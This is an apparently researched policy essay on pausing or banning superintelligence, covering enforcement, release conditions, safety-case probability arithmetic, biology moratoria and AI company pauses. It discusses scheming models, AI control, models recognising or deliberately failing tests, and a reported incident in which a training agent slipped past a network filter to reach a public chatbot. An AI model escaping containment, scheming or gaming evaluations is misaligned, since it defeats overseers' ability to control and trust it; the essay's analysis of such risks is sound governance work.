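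Carlsmith considers algorithmic progress one of the biggest obstacles to a long ban. He cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a ban, since fewer people would work on it with fewer chips. But as the previous sections explained, foreign inspectors can hardly detect such research. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty against it. He concludes that many countries acting together could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but is much less hopeful that they could do so for decades.

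Hanson adds that the number of countries, companies and other organisations that can afford powerful AI is rising fast. His other, more unusual reasons are that he thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, and that he would highly value a successful AI civilisation even if it had no humans in it. Anyone who shares those two views will think almost any global enforcement does more harm than good. Most supporters of a ban reject both views, so arguing about enforcement won't settle their dispute with him.

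#### The advantage to those who defy the ban

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues for continuing because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He also argues that carefully built AI systems will be among the best defences against carelessly built or misused ones. A ban that only careful developers obeyed would therefore remove this defence while other developers kept building dangerous systems.

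That is the strongest practical objection to a ban that not everyone follows. It is weaker against a ban that China also follows, since then neither country would build the technology first. It also assumes that developers can make the defensive systems safe, which supporters of a ban doubt. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, while MIRI wants nobody to proceed until someone has shown that it is possible.

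*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) extends the worry to groups within a country. It argues that if the law restricts powerful models, only organisations rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them will have them. This objection is strongest against rules that let a few large companies continue. Under a prohibition, those companies would have to stop too, so there would be no new frontier models to steal from them, though a government with a secret project would remain a problem.

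Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restraint could help authoritarian countries. Even a fair agreement gives the trailing country time to catch up. MIRI concedes that its plan would give up the American lead. The plan would rely on the threat of sanctions, and ultimately of sabotage or force, to stop a country that broke the agreement. That threat might deter cheating, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war.

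#### Concentration of power

Carlsmith thinks a national AI regulator could approve systems without building them, as aviation agencies do with aircraft, so he worries less about domestic law than about agreements between rival countries. If the United States had to show an international body why its next system was safe, it would have to reveal valuable secrets to people who might pass them to China. China would have the same fear about the United States. The two countries might ban all further development, merge it into one shared project, or leave enforcement to whichever country was strongest. The last two options would concentrate extraordinary power, which Carlsmith calls his most important worry about restraint.

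MIRI accepts that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but thinks the alternative is worse. If a private company builds superintelligence and manages to control it, between one and ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer to the claim that leaving companies alone would keep power dispersed, but it doesn't show that the agency enforcing the ban could be trusted with its powers.

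Plan A is meant to spread power as well as freeze it. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that research would become transparent and many companies and countries would catch up with the frontier, so that no small group could get far ahead. The disadvantage is that more of them could then make the final dash if the agreement failed.

### What a slowdown needs and what only a prohibition needs

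The five premises don't all matter equally to someone who wants only a moderate slowdown.

| Premise | What a moderate slowdown needs | What a prohibition needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe | Developers could reduce some dangers if they had more time | No available method is good enough to go ahead, even slowly |
| Tests can't settle it | Nothing, since a fixed wait applies to every model | Regulators can't simply approve the safe systems |
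| Nobody could reverse a failure | Helpful, but slowing down can also prevent smaller disasters | People can't afford to learn from a failed attempt |
| Research can continue | Some useful learning in the time gained | Enough learning from permitted systems to make the forbidden ones safe |
| Enforcement is good enough | One country can act alone while its lead lasts | Every country able to build it complies, or others stop it, for as long as the research takes |

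The case for a slowdown therefore requires only a weaker form of three premises and doesn't require the other two. This explains how Amodei can call for slower development while rejecting a pause, because he accepts that companies are moving too fast to be safe but not that development would be unsafe at any speed. Lifland thinks the research would take longer than the American lead allows, so a slowdown by the United States alone can't be enough.

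They also disagree about timing. *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists the usual reasons for pausing later: better AI could help with the research, the public may tolerate only one pause, people may turn against AI safety if nothing bad happens, and today's models aren't dangerous enough. MIRI replies that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which is much more intrusive. Stopping early gives researchers weaker models to study but makes the ban easier to enforce.

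Carlsmith's position is between the two. He wants governments to build the ability to stop AI development and to use it when safety requires, even if it works for only a few years. He would rather they restrain development at each new level of capability, with a real way to get permission for the next step, than impose a single long pause after which the race resumes. But he accepts that if the available forms of restraint turn out to be bad enough, continuing may be the better choice, even with a substantial risk from misaligned AI.

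He rejects the advice of some ban supporters to give up technical alignment work and campaign only for an international ban. That advice makes sense only for someone confident that humanity can't survive without a ban lasting decades. If the ban breaks down early, the main protection left is whatever alignment researchers have learned by then. Their work is also what allows the ban to end if it holds.

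## What would have to be shown before a prohibition ended

A ban on superintelligence "until it can be done safely" does not specify who decides when that condition is met, or on what evidence. If the condition is too easy to meet, the ban will end while the danger remains, and if nobody can meet it, the ban will become permanent. Two governments could accept Lifland's aim of waiting until people know with high confidence how to build such systems safely, and still argue for years about whether that point had come.

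### Four kinds of release condition

The burden of proof falls on whoever has to persuade the decision-maker. If they fail, the other side gets its way.

| Release condition | Who decides | Who bears the burden of proof | How the ban could end too early | How it could last forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Whoever chooses and counts the experts | People who want to resume | The experts have a stake in resuming, or agree and are wrong | A large minority never agrees |
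| Risk threshold | A regulator who estimates the risk | The developer | The regulator starts out too optimistic or overrates the evidence | No available test provides enough evidence |
| List of demonstrated techniques | The body that writes the list and checks each item | The developer | The techniques work in tests but fail on stronger systems | The list includes something impossible, or keeps growing |
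| Fixed date with renewal | A legislature, or the parties to a treaty | People who want the ban to continue | A renewal vote fails before researchers have finished | Renewal becomes routine |

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 makes expert consensus and public support the conditions for ending its prohibition. Negotiators would not have to define safety in advance, but they would have to decide who counts as an expert. Suppose a treaty requires two thirds of a panel of AI researchers to agree that a system would be safe. If 90% of researchers at AI companies think so and 50% of those elsewhere do, a panel drawn equally from both groups would approve the system, with 70% in favor. If only a quarter of the panel came from companies, 60% would be in favor, which is too few to approve it.

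A list of techniques is easier to check. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposal that comes close to one. Jakub Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common capability limits until they truly understand what their models are doing and have better tools for monitoring them, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He hasn't said where the first limit should be.

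Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if somebody later defines "sufficient", but until then a company could call almost any safeguard sufficient. However, a list of required safeguards fixed too early could become outdated. A list from 2025 might well have included monitoring a model's written reasoning, which has since become less reliable.

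A ban with a fixed end date expires unless somebody extends it. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the pause lasted about a year. Extending it was fairly easy because only a few dozen scientists had to agree. Extending a treaty would require many governments to agree each time. If safety research takes 20 years, a five-year ban must be renewed three times, and if each renewal has an 80% chance of success, the ban has only a 51% chance of lasting long enough.

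People also disagree about which failure to fear more. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about a technology this valuable. She compares people who worry that it would to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. wolajacy, who expects a pause to be hard to reverse, thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

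Grace is probably right that the demand for AI would survive. But if the law requires evidence that nobody can produce, people who want to resume can do so only by getting the condition repealed or weakened. A ban that is too strict could therefore also end too early.

### How much evidence a risk threshold requires

In an essay from early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined what a strict threshold would require for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. A "high-assurance" safety case would have to show that the company developing it had a very low total chance of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps below 0.25%. Much of the difficulty comes from scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others.

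The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before ÷ likelihood ratio

A risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and a risk of 0.25% to odds of about 0.0025. Going from the first to the second therefore takes a likelihood ratio of about 100. The table gives the ratio for other starting points and targets.

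| Risk before the evidence | To reach 5% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 99 | 399 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 3% | Already below | 3 | 12 |

Greenblatt thinks the early evidence could at best lower the probability of scheming to about 3%. That would require reassuring results from the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, which he considers only about 15% likely. The company would then still need a ratio of about 12 (he says 13) to lower the probability to 0.25%.

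The company might meet the target by arguing that its safeguards would prevent a disaster even if the model were scheming, an approach known as AI control. Greenblatt sees a 40% chance that control can't achieve a tenfold improvement without making the company uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that it can't achieve even a fourfold one. By the formula, a fourfold improvement lowers 3% to 0.77%, and a tenfold one lowers it to 0.31%, which still just misses the target.

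Adding more tests may not be enough to show that a model is safe. If a dangerous model had an independent 10% chance of passing each test, and safe models always passed, a safe model would be 100 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass two tests. If instead 10% of dangerous models recognise every test and always pass, a safe model can never be more than 10 times as likely to pass them all. A regulator who starts with a 20% estimate that the model is dangerous then can't get below 2.4%, however many tests it passes.

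A foreign government stealing the model's weights would be a danger in addition to scheming, so Greenblatt thinks the safety case would also require protection against the best-resourced attacks by the most capable states. He doubts that any company could achieve this within four years without crippling its productivity.

AI could speed up the work. In Greenblatt's optimistic estimate, earlier AI systems would provide the equivalent of six extra years of safety and security research. But five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times faster, and the company would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

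Overall, he puts the chance that companies succeed at less than 20% if they build such AI within four years. He doesn't expect them to delay building it until they succeed, because the delay would probably last many years and ruin any company that stopped alone. He also thinks an unusually responsible company probably shouldn't stop, since it could use its position to reduce the danger from its rivals.

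A prohibition that bound every company would remove the four-year deadline and the competitive disadvantage, but the company would still need just as much evidence. Greenblatt points out that a system could have an 80% chance of being safe without anyone being able to become confident that it is. A strict threshold would then keep a safe system off the market indefinitely because nobody could prove it was safe.

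From a starting point of 3%, a 1% target requires only a quarter as much evidence as a 0.25% target. Greenblatt picked 0.25% as roughly the point where further delay would no longer be worthwhile on typical moral views, though he is sympathetic to 1%. Ideally, he would apply the limit to the whole industry. If five companies each took a separate 0.25% risk, the total would be about 1.2%.

The starting estimate matters just as much. Given the same evidence, with a ratio of 100, a regulator who started at 20% would end at 0.25%, while one who started at 50% would end at 1%. Whoever appoints the regulator could therefore decide the outcome without changing the law. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on the starting estimate before they see a particular model's results, though they would probably find that negotiation difficult too.

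### Three pauses in biology

#### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The pause was voluntary, and there is no well-known case of anyone breaking it.

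About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories, and often bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed about a year to make such bacteria, which some participants had thought would take only weeks. An early version survived without a nutrient he expected it to need, so he had to disable more genes. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and started to relax them a few years later, when experience suggested that the risks were much smaller than people had feared.

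#### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, usually so that researchers can learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy.

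This took more than three years. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review panel to judge, among other things, whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day.

The pause therefore produced a process for making decisions, but no new way to make the experiments safe. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, and critics complained that too little research required its review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause until the government had a stricter policy.

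#### Heritable gene editing

By 2015, a technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to edit the DNA of human embryos. The organisers of an international summit that December said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start pregnancies until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society had reached a broad consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. The superintelligence statement sets similar conditions on science and public support.

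The summit had no power to enforce this or to declare that anyone had met the conditions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Neither condition had been met. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

In 2019 a group of prominent scientists proposed replacing the open-ended condition with a fixed ban of perhaps five years. Countries could then allow specific uses after public discussion. At a third summit, in 2023, the organisers still considered heritable editing unacceptable. Researchers have improved the technique since 2015, but a pause on using it doesn't by itself create a consensus or establish how safe it must be.

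#### When a halt produced the procedure

The recombinant DNA pause is the only one of the three that clearly led to the safety procedures needed to end it. The biologists who had stopped work could develop those procedures themselves, and they badly wanted to resume. They had a meeting only months away, and they already knew how to handle dangerous microbes in sealed laboratories. They could also allow the safer experiments before working out how to make the riskiest ones safe.

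AI companies have the same combination of skill and motive, so a halt might speed up work on containment and monitoring. Aligning superintelligence is less like the problem at Asilomar, because nobody has an established method to adapt. A capable AI agent may look for ways to escape a laboratory, which weakened bacteria don't do. Researchers also faced little commercial pressure in 1974, two years before the founding of Genentech, the first big company to use the technique.

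The good outcome in biology also depended partly on luck. The experiments turned out to be less dangerous than Berg's committee feared, so no one found out whether the precautions would have stopped a serious hazard. Biologists relaxed the rules after learning from experiments they had allowed. Developers could learn this way from moderately capable AI, but not from a superintelligent system if the first serious failure would be irreversible.

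He Jiankui's experiment needed only a small team and an ordinary clinic. Building frontier AI still takes a large data centre, so a ban on it would be easier to enforce than the summit's statement. A ban will become harder to enforce if better algorithms let small groups build dangerous systems.

### Pauses at AI companies

OpenAI had a clear condition for ending its pause in September 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent OpenAI was training to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own defences.

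The pause ended on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had tightened security controls and barred internet access during frontier training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its strongest models now continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

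As at Asilomar, the halt quickly led to better containment because engineers knew what had failed and roughly how to fix it. But OpenAI already had a safety case for the training run, which assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitors would catch it if it did. The chance that such an assumption is false can account for most of the remaining risk in Greenblatt's calculation. Suppose an argument would eliminate a 3% risk if its assumptions were true, but there is a 10% chance that one is false and the risk is unchanged. The remaining risk is then 0.3%, which is still above his target.

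On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

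An earlier pause shows how much a pause's length can depend on the condition for ending it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It was still holding its largest planned run until smaller experiments provided "more evidence of alignment". Engineers can finish a list of security repairs, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough.

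The same announcement includes an unusually clear rule about the burden of proof. If monitors raise a top-priority alarm and the on-call teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is practical because a mistaken pause may waste only a few hours of computing, whereas applying the same rule to a whole industry would cause far greater losses.

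Besides delaying the training of its next model, Anthropic will hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, a condition Amodei announced in November. The condition suits the problem of misuse fairly well, because testers can measure how well a filter works before release. Lost sales also give Anthropic a strong reason to improve the filters, but an equally strong reason to decide that they are good enough. Holding back release does much less about loss of control, since a model can cause trouble inside the company before any customer uses it.

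### Pauses that set a trigger as well

A conditional pause lets development continue until a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, then stops it until the developer shows that the danger won't occur. Governments therefore have to agree on when to stop as well as when to restart. Supporters think such a law would be easier to pass than an immediate ban, because people who doubt that AI will soon be dangerous can expect the pause never to take effect.

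In a 2023 online debate about the idea, its defender argued that the pause has to be triggered before a model can copy itself out of the company during training or testing, or deliberately fail the tests. The defender thought both were extremely difficult, probably beyond what a person in the model's position could do, so a pause that started when a model passed 10 of 12 tests of autonomous ability would almost certainly come in time.

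That confidence looks less justified now. The agent that escaped OpenAI's filter got out of its restricted environment during training, though it didn't copy itself, and many models can tell when they are being tested. A cautious government would therefore set the trigger well below the level it considered dangerous.

A fixed margin in capability gives developers less time to stop as AI progress accelerates. Suppose the trigger for stopping is set at half the dangerous level. If capability doubles every four months, developers have four months to stop. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month and inspectors test models every two months, a model could pass both levels between two tests. Westover compares stopping this late to braking only when a car is near the edge of a cliff.

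A critic in the 2023 debate asked why a trigger with a sensible margin wouldn't already have gone off. On this view, an immediate pause is a conditional pause with the largest possible margin. The critic also worried that better algorithms could let other developers reach the same capability after the pause began. The defender replied that such algorithmic progress would undermine an immediate pause too, and that inspectors should keep testing the strongest models during a pause and tighten the limits if necessary.

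OpenAI has its own conditional pause. Fortune (2026) reports that under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. For cyberattacks, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target with no human guidance. The European Union's AI Act requires frontier companies to have a policy of this sort, but OpenAI's framework is voluntary.

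The trigger was met on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September and announced stronger safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it did slow down and add protections, but the delay was short.

Read literally, the release condition that Fortune quotes requires OpenAI only to specify a standard, not to show that any model meets it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while such a model is in development. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A law could use the same trigger but give the decision to an agency that doesn't lose money while the model is on hold.
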